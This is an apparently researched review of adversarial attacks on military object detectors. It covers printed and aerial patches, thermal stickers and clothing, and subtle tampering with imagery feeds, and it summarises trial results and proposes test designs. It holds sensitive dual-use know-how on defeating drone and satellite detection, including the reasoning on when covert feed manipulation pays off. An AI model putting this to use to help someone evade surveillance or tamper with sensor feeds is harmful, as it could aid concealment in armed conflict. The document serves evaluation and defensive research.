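An attacker who expects these losses can design a smoother pattern from the start. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the strength of the total variation penalty for patterned strips placed digitally around cars. They measured objectness, a detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The strips lowered objectness by 33% on average without the penalty and by 81% with a moderate penalty. A very strong penalty made the strips nearly uniform in colour, but they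 still lowered objectness by 47%, compared with 21% for random strips. Some of the effect therefore seems to need little fine detail, although this experiment did not vary the viewing distance.

### The first dispute about distance

Researchers noticed early that adversarial patterns become less effective when printed and photographed. According to Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Kurakin and colleagues observed this with a smartphone, and Lu and colleagues (2017) confirmed it for different angles and distances in *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*. As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures the sign at many sizes within a few seconds, so a pattern that works at only one or two of them is a minor danger.

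Lu and colleagues' result holds for patterns made for a single view, but not for patterns optimized over many views. Athalye and colleagues showed this with expectation over transformation, which they used to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most viewpoints.

The answer did not establish how wide a range of distances one pattern can cover. Wang and colleagues list commonly used settings that scale the pattern to between 0.25 and 1.25 times its original size, a fivefold range. When a drone approaches from 1 kilometre to 120 metres, a patch grows about eightfold in its camera image. If the drone starts at 5 kilometres, the patch grows about 42-fold. An attacker can widen the simulated range, but the same pattern then has to work both when its squares appear as large blocks and when they blur together.

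D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how adversarial patches lose their effect with distance, at a very small scale, in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. They put printed patches on a stop sign in front of a model car's camera. At 30 centimetres, their three large patches lowered the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, from 0.78 without a patch. At 90 centimetres, they lowered it by no more than 0.013, from 0.90. The detector recognized the bare sign at least as well at 90 centimetres as at 30, so the patches lost their effect well before the sign became hard to see.

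Plain squares also produced much of the effect. At 30 centimetres, a large white square lowered confidence by 0.27 and a black one by 0.23. At 60 centimetres, the black square lowered confidence more than any of the optimized patterns did.

### A drone trial with no successes

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a RAND trial in the Californian desert. A drone photographer shot 22 videos of a Jeep, mostly from 400 feet (about 122 metres), though in some the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the vehicle. The sun was bright, and dust and trees sometimes hid part of the Jeep.

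The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. One was trained only on everyday photographs and was useless on overhead images even without an attack. The team trained the other three further, one each on satellite images from the xView dataset, aerial images from the COWC dataset, and drone images of a military Humvee. With full access to each model, they optimized square patches 160 or 320 pixels wide. The table gives the digital results for the larger patches. Recall is the average share of real objects that the detector finds, while mAP also falls when the detector reports objects that don't exist.

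| Further training | No patch: mAP / recall | Random patch: mAP / recall | Optimized patch: mAP / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Aircraft pictures | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

Recall hardly changed despite the fall from 0.71 to 0.02. The detector still found the Humvee almost as often as before, but it also reported many that weren't there. The patch would therefore do little to help a crew hide, though it might help a lot in creating false targets. On the aircraft pictures, the patch did suppress real detections, but a random patch of the same size was enough to remove more than a third of them.

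For the physical test, Hartnett and colleagues printed patches on sheets 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, attached one to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route. They also tried smaller sheets and fabric paper. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The detector reported no false objects on the patch and kept detecting the Jeep, sometimes labelling it a "haul truck". This result is more negative than that of RAND's wider report, which put the distance limit for patches on a Jeep at about 100 feet.

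Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. Printing had not destroyed the pattern, since close-up phone pictures of the printed patches did produce false detections. Patches inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked, which largely rules out the scenery.

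Their own figures support this. A pixel in the satellite pictures covers about 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide covered a square of ground about 48 metres wide, roughly ten times the length of a car. The printed patch was one-fortieth as wide and fitted on the roof of the Jeep.

The patch almost certainly also reached the detector with too few pixels. A frame 1,920 pixels wide would have to show an area less than 15 metres across to put 160 pixels across the 1.2-metre patch, but one of the trial's aerial shots shows three cabins, a garage and several vehicles. Hartnett and colleagues do not specify the drone's lens, so the actual pixel count is unknown, but in a frame showing an area 100 metres across, the patch would be 23 pixels wide.

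Only one patch, the smaller one for the satellite model, was trained at varied scales, from half to double its 160-pixel size. It did no better, but even its smallest training size, 80 pixels, was more than three times the size it would be in a 100-metre frame. The team used no other form of expectation over transformation and acknowledges that this may have weakened the attacks.

The detectors were also weak. Hartnett and colleagues trained each for between one and eight hours, and the satellite version scored an mAP of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for the winner of the competition that used the same pictures. They argue that real users will often run lightly trained models in unfamiliar conditions. That is plausible for the defender, but an attacker preparing against a particular drone has good reason to match the pattern to it.

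The trial is good evidence that a patch designed at one scale fails at a very different one. It provides little evidence about a patch designed for the right camera, height and vehicle, and Hartnett and colleagues do not claim that every physical attack would fail. Designing such a patch is still difficult in practice, because a crew can learn from a captured drone which lens to expect, but not how high the next drone will fly.

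### Patches that worked from 40 and 60 metres

Before these trials, most work on aerial patches was digital. According to Du et al., den Hollander et al. (2020) designed patches against aerial detection but did not test them by printing them and photographing them from the air.

Du and colleagues filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They targeted YOLOv3, a fast detector they had trained further on the COWC dataset. They either placed a printed sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on a car's roof or laid three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around the car.

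Unlike the RAND team, they simulated each patch at roughly its real size in the scene and varied its scale, rotation, brightness and contrast. They also optimized each patch on pictures of the same street or car park. This is a large advantage, but a crew could realistically have it if they can fly their own drone over their parking place.

Du and colleagues report the detector's average objectness with the patch as a percentage of its average without the patch. In the side street, roof patches reduced it to between 20% and 34%. Results varied much more in the car park, from 21% for a blue car to 51% for a grey one and 75% for a white one.

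Lowering a car's score hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. One street car's score fell from 0.91 to 0.29, which is below a typical threshold of 0.5. But a car that starts at 0.9 and keeps 75% of its score ends at 0.675, so the detector still reports it.

The team printed no random patches for comparison. In digital tests, random roof patches lowered objectness by 29% in the street and by 51% in the car park. The printed patches lowered it by far more than 29% in the street, so the optimization probably mattered there. In the car park, the printed patches for the grey and white cars did no better than the digital random patches, so merely covering the roof might explain their effect.

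Woo and Lee's table of physical results, for printed patches seen from the same two heights, repeats the figures of Du and colleagues, whom they cite. The numbers of video frames also match. The two papers therefore contain one physical trial between them, and the table does not independently confirm these findings. Woo and Lee's new results are digital, including the smoothing test.

Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating rain, fog and other weather during optimization does not help, as Du and colleagues had found. In both studies, patches trained with weather lowered objectness less than patches trained without it. But in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons, the patches trained with weather lowered mAP more, so whether weather training helps an attacker depends on the measure. For the roof patch on unaltered pictures, mAP was 4.1% with weather training and 6.0% without.

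A pattern that does better in digital tests can do worse outdoors. In the digital tests of Du and colleagues, strips around the car lowered objectness by 81%, and roof patches lowered it by 71%. Outdoors, the roof patches were clearly better, as the strips left 43% of normal objectness for one car and 75% for another. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb the position of the strips relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *CBA* (2023) also propose patterns in the target's surroundings. With these, a crew would not have to cover its vehicle, but the outdoor results of Du and colleagues are a reason to test them outdoors before trusting their digital scores.

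### The effect of height

*EVD4UAV*, by Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024), has the clearest measurements over several heights. They took 6,284 pictures, looking almost straight down from 50, 70 and 90 metres, and digitally pasted patches onto the vehicles. The patches were 50 pixels wide at 50 metres, 40 at 70 metres and 30 at 90 metres. A real patch that was 50 pixels wide at 50 metres would be 36 pixels wide at 70 metres and 28 at 90 metres, so the scaling is close to correct. The table shows each detector's mAP at a 50% overlap threshold, for patches designed against that detector.

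| Detector | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m | Random pattern at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

All three attacks were weakest at 90 metres, though not all declined steadily with height. Random patterns had little effect at any height, so covering the roof does not explain the results. At lower heights, some patches also worked against models they were not designed for. At 50 metres, the patch designed against YOLOv8 cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.51 and DETR's to 0.31, which was lower than DETR's mAP with the patch designed against it. At 90 metres, no detector's mAP fell below 0.86 with a patch designed against a different detector.

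Sun and colleagues then shrank the YOLOv8 patch further. At 20 pixels or fewer, it had almost no effect on YOLOv8 at 70 or 90 metres. At 30 pixels, mAP was 0.84 at 50 metres, 0.40 at 70 and 0.75 at 90. Pixel count therefore explains only part of the patch's effect, since the same 30 pixels cover a larger share of a vehicle seen from higher up. Sun and colleagues also shrank a finished pattern rather than designing one for the smaller size, so 20 pixels is not a general limit.

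The car-park and street trials may be a counterexample. Du and colleagues describe their images as similar to those in COWC, where each pixel covers about 15 centimetres. If the detector received the images at that scale, a roof patch was only about 8 by 6 pixels. That size is inferred, but it suggests that a coarse pattern can work with few pixels if the attacker designs it for that resolution.

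Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, compared patterns 50 and 150 pixels wide on aircraft seen from above, designing both for each of ten detectors. The coarser, 50-pixel pattern was clearly stronger against four detectors, the finer one was clearly stronger against another four, and there was almost no difference against the remaining two. For example, the coarser pattern cut YOLOv2's average precision to 6% of its normal level, compared with 19% for the finer one, but it cut SSD's only to 25%, compared with 13%. The team chose the coarser pattern for their physical tests because they expected it to lose less in printing and photography. They tested it on model aircraft at several angles and distances, but they show only example pictures and give no success rates.

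The next table brings the aerial studies together. Their measures differ too much for a ranking.

| Study | Height | Patch | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 122 m | 1.2 m square, printed | Faster R-CNN, four versions | No successful frame |
| Du and colleagues, street | 40 m | 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof, printed | YOLOv3 | Objectness at 20–34% of normal |
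| Du and colleagues, street | 40 m | Three strips of 3.2 × 0.2 m around the car, printed | YOLOv3 | Objectness at 43–75% of normal |
| Du and colleagues, car park | 60 m | 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof, printed | YOLOv3 | Objectness at 21–75% of normal |
| Sun and colleagues | 50–90 m | 50 to 30 pixels, digital | Faster R-CNN, DETR, YOLOv8 | mAP from 0.10 to 0.87 |
| Lian and colleagues | Existing overhead pictures | 50-pixel pattern scaled to each aircraft, digital | Ten detectors | Average precision at 6–84% of normal |

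None of the printed patches in the table worked from above 60 metres, and no study shows one working against a moving military vehicle. These studies also do not measure success at the shallow angles from which a small attack drone often approaches.

### Realistic rendering

Filming real patches is expensive, and pasting a flat square into a picture leaves out most of what weakens a real patch. For their *REAP* benchmark, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) instead simulated patches on street photographs with more than 14,000 traffic signs. They estimated the perspective and lighting of each sign so that software could draw a patch on it roughly as it would appear in that photograph. They found that success in simpler simulations did not predict success on *REAP*, and that patches may be less of a threat than earlier work suggested.

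A similar collection for military vehicles would let researchers test thousands of patterns before painting any. It would be harder to build, because a sign is flat while a truck has several surfaces at different angles, and netting moves in the wind. The renderer would also have to add haze, motion blur and compression in the order they occur. Researchers would still need some real flights to check the rendered images.

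### A test over range and resolution

A decisive trial would choose the drone's height to put a set number of pixels on the patch. With the example camera, a 1.2-metre patch spans 128 pixels at 136 metres. Doubling the distance five times reduces that to 4 pixels at 4.3 kilometres. At each of the six distances, the drone should film the patch face-on and from 30, 60 and 75 degrees.

A test could place four identical trucks in the same scene and swap their positions between flights. One would have standard camouflage, one a random pattern, and two would have patterns optimized for the detector, one for a narrow range of sizes and the other for the whole range. The random and optimized patterns should all use the same paints, and the random pattern should have squares the same size as those in the whole-range pattern. Six distances and four angles give 24 combinations. Making 20 separate recordings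 of each, 480 in all, would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 50% in each combination.

Researchers could use a second lens to separate the effect of losing pixels from the effects of the air. A 50-millimetre lens at 543 metres and a 200-millimetre lens at 2.2 kilometres both put 32 pixels on the patch. If the pattern works only at the shorter distance, haze or shimmering air is the likely cause of the failure at the longer one. Researchers could also shrink the close-up footage digitally and see whether that alone reproduces the failures.

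The main score should be how often the detector finds each truck, at a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms on ordinary footage. Researchers should count false detections on the pattern separately, because mAP combines them with missed trucks in a single score, as the Humvee result showed.

The same result would have different consequences for reconnaissance and attack drones. Suppose the optimized patterns beat the random one only when they cover at least 32 pixels, while the detector finds the truck in standard camouflage at 8 pixels. A reconnaissance drone with the example camera could then search from 0.6 to 2.2 kilometres away with little risk from these patterns. An attack drone closing at 25 metres per second would enter the range where the patterns work about 22 seconds before impact, and its operator may already have marked the truck by then.

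## What can an attacker change in a thermal infrared image?

The distance tests described so far used colour cameras. At night a drone needs a thermal camera, and paint that disrupts detection in colour images may not show up in thermal ones. An attacker can still create warm and cold areas on a target, and such patterns have hidden people and cars from detectors a few metres away. Nobody has yet shown that these patterns would hide a truck at several hundred metres.

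### Temperature, material and reflection

All objects give off heat radiation, and they give off more when they are warmer. A typical thermal camera measures this radiation in the long-wave infrared, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, and shows the amount as a shade of grey. The amount also depends on the material's emissivity, which is the radiation its surface gives off as a share of the most that any surface could give off at the same temperature. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts emissivity at around 0.1 for aluminium and 0.8 for the surface of a car. An aluminium sticker can therefore look cold on a car door of the same temperature.

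Surfaces also reflect heat radiation from their surroundings. If an opaque surface has emissivity ε, the total radiation leaving each square metre is

εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴,

where T is the temperature of the surface in kelvin, Tₛ is the temperature of whatever it reflects, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The table uses this formula to estimate how warm painted steel and aluminium would appear to a camera that takes every surface for a perfect emitter. The estimates are rough, because the formula covers all wavelengths and the camera records only some of them.

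| Case | Panel temperature | Temperature it reflects | Painted steel appears | Aluminium appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel over a hot engine | 90 °C | 25 °C | 80 °C | 34 °C |
| Panel warmed by the sun | 35 °C | 25 °C | 33 °C | 26 °C |
| Panel as warm as its surroundings | 25 °C | 25 °C | 25 °C | 25 °C |
| Cold panel in warmer surroundings | 5 °C | 15 °C | 7 °C | 14 °C |
| Roof under a clear night sky | 10 °C | −30 °C | 3 °C | −25 °C |

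The same sticker can thus make a cold mark, a warm mark or no mark. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEC-Patch* that patterns based on emissivity are more reliable than heated or cooled ones, because a change in air temperature makes the whole pattern brighter or darker but preserves its relative contrast. However, they assume that the target is warmer than its surroundings and emits more radiation than it reflects. A truck that has stood in the shade all day may be no warmer than its surroundings, and bare aluminium often reflects more than it emits.

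Printed colour has little direct effect on a thermal image, because most paints have a similarly high emissivity whatever their colour. It can have an indirect effect in sunshine, where dark paint gets hotter than light paint.

### Why epsilon has no thermal counterpart

A norm-bounded attacker sets every pixel value separately. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) began by optimizing each pixel of a patch this way against an infrared detector. In simulation, the patch cut the detector's accuracy by about 75%, but they abandoned it because they could not reproduce so many fine shades of grey with real heat sources. They replaced it with a pattern of 22 warm spots, each as blurred as a small bulb looks to a thermal camera. This pattern had almost a thousand times fewer adjustable settings and still lowered average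 precision by 64%.

Heat spreads, so heated patterns lose their sharp edges. Pieces of material with different emissivities keep theirs, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvDyn* that each piece can take only two or three states. Their device is a panel of 24 cells. If each cell is either warm or cold, the panel can show about 16.8 million patterns, as many as a digital attacker can make by changing three pixels in an 8-bit greyscale image.

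The same grey value can represent different temperatures in different images, because thermal cameras commonly stretch the range of temperatures in view over the available shades. The panel made by Chen and colleagues produces differences of 2 to 3 °C. If the scene spans 40 °C and the stretching is even, that is 13 to 19 of 255 steps, well over the usual limit of 8. If a burning vehicle comes into view and the span grows to 200 °C, the same pattern amounts to only 3 or 4 steps and falls within the limit, although the panel is unchanged. It would be more useful to limit the number of warm or cold regions the attacker can make, their size, and how far their apparent temperature differs from the rest of the target.

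An attacker can also exploit the camera's image processing. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks on self-driving cars, reports that the study *Heat is On* examined how commercial thermal cameras equalize and calibrate their images. The study's attacks reduced mean average precision by roughly 50% for pedestrian detection and 45% for combined colour and thermal detection. According to the survey, such attacks require more knowledge of the camera than a patch does, but less control of the scene.

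### Trials on people

Zhu, Li and colleagues built their pattern from bulbs on a board 35 centimetres square. People carried it towards a thermal camera at 3 to 15 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees either side, then repeated the walk with a blank board and with no board. The board with bulbs lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 34.48% and the blank board lowered it by 14.91%, so more than two fifths of the effect came from covering part of the body.

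Most later attacks needed no power supply. In 2022 some of the same researchers covered clothing with insulating material in a pattern like a QR code. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* that the clothing worked from several angles but looked strange and took seven people 15 days to make. Other teams used hot and cold blocks (2023), insulating patches with optimized outlines (2023) and curved cold strips (2024). According to the car sticker study, the blocks and patches typically worked at 3 to 6 metres and within 30 degrees of a frontal view.

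Several of these attacks did badly when other researchers tested them digitally. Chen and colleagues found that the shaped patches hid 24% of people from YOLOv5, compared with 5% for a random patch and 81% for their own pattern. *Thermal Topology Collapse*, which proposes a single pattern of cold patches for everyone, reports average success rates against YOLOv3 of 45% for the hot and cold blocks and 55% for its own design. These researchers had an interest in beating earlier methods, and they also changed the task, because the earlier teams had adjusted their patterns to each image, though an army would prefer a pattern that works without adjustment.

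The next table lists the main physical trials since then, with each detector's confidence threshold. A dash means the trial report gives no figure.

| Trial | Distance | Angles | Detector and threshold | Missed with the pattern | Missed in control tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, insulated clothing, indoors | 3–7 m | All round | YOLOv9, 0.7 | 80% | 27% with random patches, 7% in ordinary clothes |
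| The same, outdoors | 3–7 m | All round | YOLOv9, 0.7 | 77% | 23% with random patches, 8% in ordinary clothes |
| *Thermal Topology Collapse*, cold patches | 4.8–8.4 m | – | YOLOv3, 0.5 | 93% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, foil patches, indoors | 2–8 m | Up to 45° either side | YOLOv5, 0.3 | 94% | 1% with no patch |

The clothing trial has the best controls. Optimizing the patches' placement instead of choosing it at random added about 54 percentage points both indoors and outdoors, so covering the body explains only a small part of the result. Zhu and colleagues report that even fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, perhaps because the wearer still appears as a cold, person-shaped figure.

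In the same trial, changes in conditions easily weakened the thermal pattern. Success fell quickly beyond 8 metres. Above about 30 °C, the insulating patches became nearly as warm as the body, and the pattern faded. When the wearers crossed their arms, success fell from 81% to 61%. Against six detectors that the clothing was not designed for, it succeeded in 19–50% of cases. A second pattern, designed against three detectors at once, raised this to 57–68%, which matters for an army that has not captured the enemy's model.

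The 93% for cold patches is harder to interpret because the trial had no blank or random patches for comparison. In simulation, the pattern hid 62% of people from the same detector, and still hid 52% when changed from the coldest shade to the warmest. The physical trial may therefore have been easier than the simulated one, and part of the effect may again come from the patches covering people.

Chen and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, are among the few who give a military purpose. Their panel can switch between a pattern for open country and one for towns. Their tests with foil patches provide some support for switching. The open-country pattern hid 91% of people in open country but only 31% in a town, where the urban pattern hid 80%. The panel hid fewer people when it showed the matching pattern, 82% in open country and 56% in a town. A single unchanging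 foil pattern hid 82% and 53% in the same settings, so the panel's results provide little support for the paper's claim that dynamic patches clearly beat static ones. The comparison is rough, though, because the foil pattern had twice as many cells.

Unlike ordinary camouflage, thermal patterns of this kind also need strong contrast. When Chen and colleagues varied the shade of their digital patch, black hid 82% of people, white 60%, and a grey close to the background only 35%. A coat with insulation hidden inside may look normal to someone nearby, but an operator viewing the thermal image could see dark squares on it.

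Retraining a detector on attacked images can make attacks less successful, but it can also reduce precision on ordinary images. When *Thermal Topology Collapse* retrained YOLOv3 mostly on attacked images, the success rate of its cold patches fell from 86% to 28%, and a redesigned pattern reached only 37%. Zhu and colleagues used one attacked image for every nine ordinary ones, and the success rate of their clothing pattern fell only from 86% to 75%. They kept the share of attacked images low because doubling or tripling it reduced precision on ordinary images by more than 10%.

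### Stickers on real cars

The car sticker study by Zhu and colleagues has the target most similar to a military vehicle. They built a digital model of a car from real thermal images, optimized five sticker shapes for it, then put aluminium stickers on two Mercedes cars. In 3,688 images from open-air and underground car parks, Faster R-CNN missed the cars 91% of the time with the engines running. It missed them 6% of the time with randomly shaped stickers and less than 1% without stickers, so the optimized shapes account for nearly all of the effect.

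After the engines had been off for an hour, the figure fell only to 88%. The researchers suggest that the pattern had become less clear. The small drop is encouraging for an attacker, but the trial took place on a sunny day at about 25 °C, and an hour is too short to show what happens to a car left outside overnight.

The researchers had first tried the method on toy-sized models, heated with hot water to imitate an engine. The detector missed 85% of the models with optimized stickers, but also 35% with random stickers and 19% with none. On real cars, it missed 6% with random stickers and less than 1% with none. Tests on model vehicles can therefore make a detector look much weaker than it is, and readers could not have seen this from the 85% figure alone.

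In simulation, the stickers' success rate mostly stayed above 80% from every side and from above, at distances of 1 to 8 metres. In the real trial, the camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high, too low to capture the view from a drone, in which a roof sticker may reflect the sky instead of walls and ground. The stickers also worked in digital tests against six other detectors, with success rates between 73% and 96%.

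### One pattern for two cameras

Some drones also carry a colour camera, as in SABER, a test programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. By day, an attacker may therefore have to fool both cameras. In the dark, the colour camera contributes little, and *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* warns that if the software then relies on thermal detections alone, a purely thermal attack can determine the result.

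*CDUPatch* hid vehicles from both colour and thermal cameras by optimizing the colours of a printed patch. A trained network predicts how each printed colour will look in infrared, and the optimizer uses both the colour and thermal images to adjust the colours. The study also introduced a dataset of paired colour and thermal drone images of vehicles at varied scales, because most existing datasets covered too few scales. Its drone images of vehicles make it closer to the military case than the trials on pedestrians. But if the colours create thermal contrast by absorbing different amounts of sunlight, the pattern should fade after sunset.

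Huang and colleagues design patches by choosing materials instead of colours. Coated aluminium can appear dark in a colour image and cold in a thermal one, while ceramic stays bright in the thermal image whatever its visible colour. Their search favours patches that fool both detectors, look unobtrusive and cover little of the vehicle, and it gives more weight to simulated scenes in which the current patch fails. They report success in detailed simulations, which are only as reliable as the assumption about reflections discussed earlier.

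An attacker who can choose colour and emissivity separately has more freedom than one who uses a print, but is still limited by the difference in resolution between the two cameras. A thermal camera usually has far fewer pixels than a colour camera, so a pattern fine enough to exploit the colour detector may appear as uniform grey in the infrared.

### Range, engines and time of day

At 1 kilometre, a 1.2-metre panel is only about 5 thermal pixels wide (with 12-micrometre pixels and a 50-millimetre lens), and blur removes more of the detail. Long-wave infrared has a wavelength nearly 20 times that of green light, so even a flawless lens at f/1 produces a blur disc about two pixels wide. Only two or three such discs fit across the panel.

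The detectors used with the bulbs and the cold patches were trained on images in which people were at least 120 pixels tall. With the same 50-millimetre lens, a person 1.75 metres tall is 120 pixels tall at about 60 metres and 7 pixels tall at 1 kilometre. Longer lenses increase the range, but the published success rates for people don't measure how well the attacks work on targets that occupy a handful of pixels. Chen and colleagues give no success rates in the main text for tests beyond 15 metres and refer to sample images instead.

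Vehicles have more room for a pattern than people do. The side of a truck, 6 metres by 2.5, covers about 25 by 10 pixels at 1 kilometre. If a pattern of six by four cells filled that side, each cell would be about 4 by 2.6 pixels, slightly larger than the blur. A coarse pattern could therefore remain visible at that range, although nobody has shown that it would fool a detector there. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, reducing the grid from eight by six cells to six by four lowered the attack's success rate by only 7 points.

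Engine heat makes the pattern harder to design. Aluminium over a 90 °C panel still appears about 9 °C warmer than surroundings at 25 °C, and it doesn't hide a hot exhaust, warm tyres or ground that the truck has heated. The pattern also has to work both when the truck has just arrived and after it has been parked all night, because the contrast between its parts changes as the engine cools.

A parked truck and the ground warm and cool at different rates over a day. They may reach the same temperature after sunrise and again after sunset, when an unpatterned truck can nearly disappear from a thermal image without any attack. A cold patch could then make the truck easier to see. On a clear night, aluminium on the roof can appear very dark because it reflects the cold sky. Low cloud is warmer and would make the aluminium appear less dark.

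Many military systems use cooled sensors, which can detect smaller temperature differences and often work in the mid-wave infrared, at 3 to 5 micrometres. Emissivity can change with wavelength, and mid-wave sensors pick up more reflected sunlight by day, so a pattern designed for one band may look different in the other. Chen and colleagues list the lack of mid-wave capability as a limitation, and none of the trials described here includes results for a cooled mid-wave camera. Cooled sensors with long lenses also recover lost detail. With 15-micrometre pixels and a 500-millimetre lens, the 1.2-metre panel would still be 8 pixels wide at 5 kilometres.

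### A trial with trucks at range

A useful trial would test whether an optimized pattern improves on the thermal netting armies already use by enough to justify the extra effort. It needs four trucks of the same type: one in ordinary paint, one under standard netting, one with the optimized pattern, and one with the same materials in random shapes as a control.

The team should film the trucks with a long-wave camera and the 50-millimetre lens from 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 metres, where a 1.2-metre panel is 40, 20, 10 and 5 pixels wide. They should record the same scenes with a cooled mid-wave camera. Filming at midday, after sunset, at midnight and after sunrise, both with trucks that have just driven for an hour and with cold ones, gives 32 combinations of distance, time and truck condition. Recording each truck 20 times in every combination, split between clear and overcast weather, would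 give 160 recordings per truck at each distance. If the recordings are roughly independent, differences of about 11 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance.

The researchers should fix the pattern before the trial and log the surface temperatures, so that if the pattern fails, they can tell whether the detector resisted it or it was not visible in the thermal image. They should also set each detector's threshold by its false alarms on ordinary footage, because the published trials used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, and a higher threshold makes it easier to hide from the detector.

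If the optimized pattern beats the random shapes only at 125 metres, it would start to work about five seconds before impact by an attack drone flying at 25 metres per second. If the pattern also beats the netting at 500 metres or more, throughout the night and with a cold engine, armies should add thermal patterns to their standard tests of reconnaissance systems.

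## When are small digital changes to an imagery feed a realistic attack?

An intruder who alters pictures on their way from the sensor to the model can set individual pixel values, which a truck's crew can't do with foil or paint. The imagery feed is therefore the most plausible place for a norm-bounded attack on a military system. But a small change is the intruder's best choice only if they can rewrite the pictures but not the model's answers, they want the attack to last a long time, and a cruder change would expose it sooner. If the army checks digital signatures, small changes lose most of their advantage.

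### Why an intruder might not do something worse

RAND's objection to digital attacks, that an intruder in the network could do more damage in other ways, applies here too. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a study from the US government's Sandia laboratories, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that an intruder will often find it more practical to attack other parts of an AI system than to calculate adversarial noise. For example, the intruder could slow the system down or tamper with the model itself. Someone who can edit the list of detections could simply delete the truck from it.

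However, RAND's wider report acknowledges that an intruder may prefer subtle changes that preserve its access. Smith and Ingram also see cyber attackers turning to manipulation of AI systems' output. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, ranks cyber access to an AI component as the most likely source of risk it considers. But these are reasons to manipulate a system quietly, which an intruder could also do by altering the model or its output instead of the imagery.

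Hartnett and colleagues describe an exception in a footnote to their paper on the drone trial. If one service collects images and another processes them, an attacker could add adversarial noise to the images in transit. An army that buys satellite pictures from a company and runs its own detector on them would fit this description. An intruder between the company and the army can't reach the model or its output, so the only alternatives to adversarial noise are other things that can be done to the pictures.

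| Option | What the model finds | What a person sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the feed | Nothing | No picture | The gap itself |
| Freeze or replay it | An old scene | An old scene | Wrong time, shadows or camera movement |
| Replace or retouch the picture | No truck | No truck | Editing traces, or another picture from the same day |
| Make a small change | No truck | The truck | Statistical traces, or repeated misses by the model |

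The separation that protects the model's output from the intruder also makes the attack harder to design, because the intruder may not know which model the second service uses and may have to rely on a substitute.

### Reading a feed and altering it

In the best-known breach of a military video feed, the attackers only viewed the video. Newspapers reported in 2009 that fighters in Iraq had captured unencrypted video from US Predator drones with a $25.95 commercial program. Military officials cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *SkyGrabber* said the fighters could not disrupt the feeds, and a defence official quoted in HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* reported no evidence of jamming or of anyone taking control of the aircraft. Anyone with a suitable receiver can copy an unprotected signal, but an attacker who wants to alter it must also make the ground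 station accept the altered version instead of the original.

Some US officers had worried about this several years earlier. Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*, based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that Joint Staff officers discussed whether Russia or China could manipulate drone video to hide troop movements. One officer's example was a commander who watches an empty feed until an enemy tank brigade arrives. More senior officers largely dismissed the concern.

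A norm-bounded perturbation could not make a video feed of tanks look empty to a commander, because the changes would be too small to hide them. An intruder would have to replace or retouch the video. Small changes became a possible substitute only when armies began using software to search images that nobody examines closely.

### When a small change is the better choice

Let s be the chance that an attack hides the truck in one picture, and q the chance that someone discovers the attack from that picture. If discovery ends the attack, the expected number of pictures out of n in which the truck stays hidden is

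s × [(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)ⁿ].

For a single picture, this is s(1 − q), so the attack that hides the truck most reliably is usually best. Over a very long series, it approaches s(1 − q)/q, so a low risk of discovery matters most. The table compares two attacks using illustrative figures. A replacement always hides the truck but carries a 5% risk of discovery per picture, while a small change works 90% of the time and carries a 0.5% risk.

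| Pictures the intruder wants to affect | Hidden by replacement | Hidden by small changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 12 | 17 |
| 100 | 19 | 71 |

An enemy preparing a single surprise attack would therefore do better to replace the picture or block the feed at the right moment. Small changes make more sense for an enemy who wants to hide a missile site from a satellite archive for a year.

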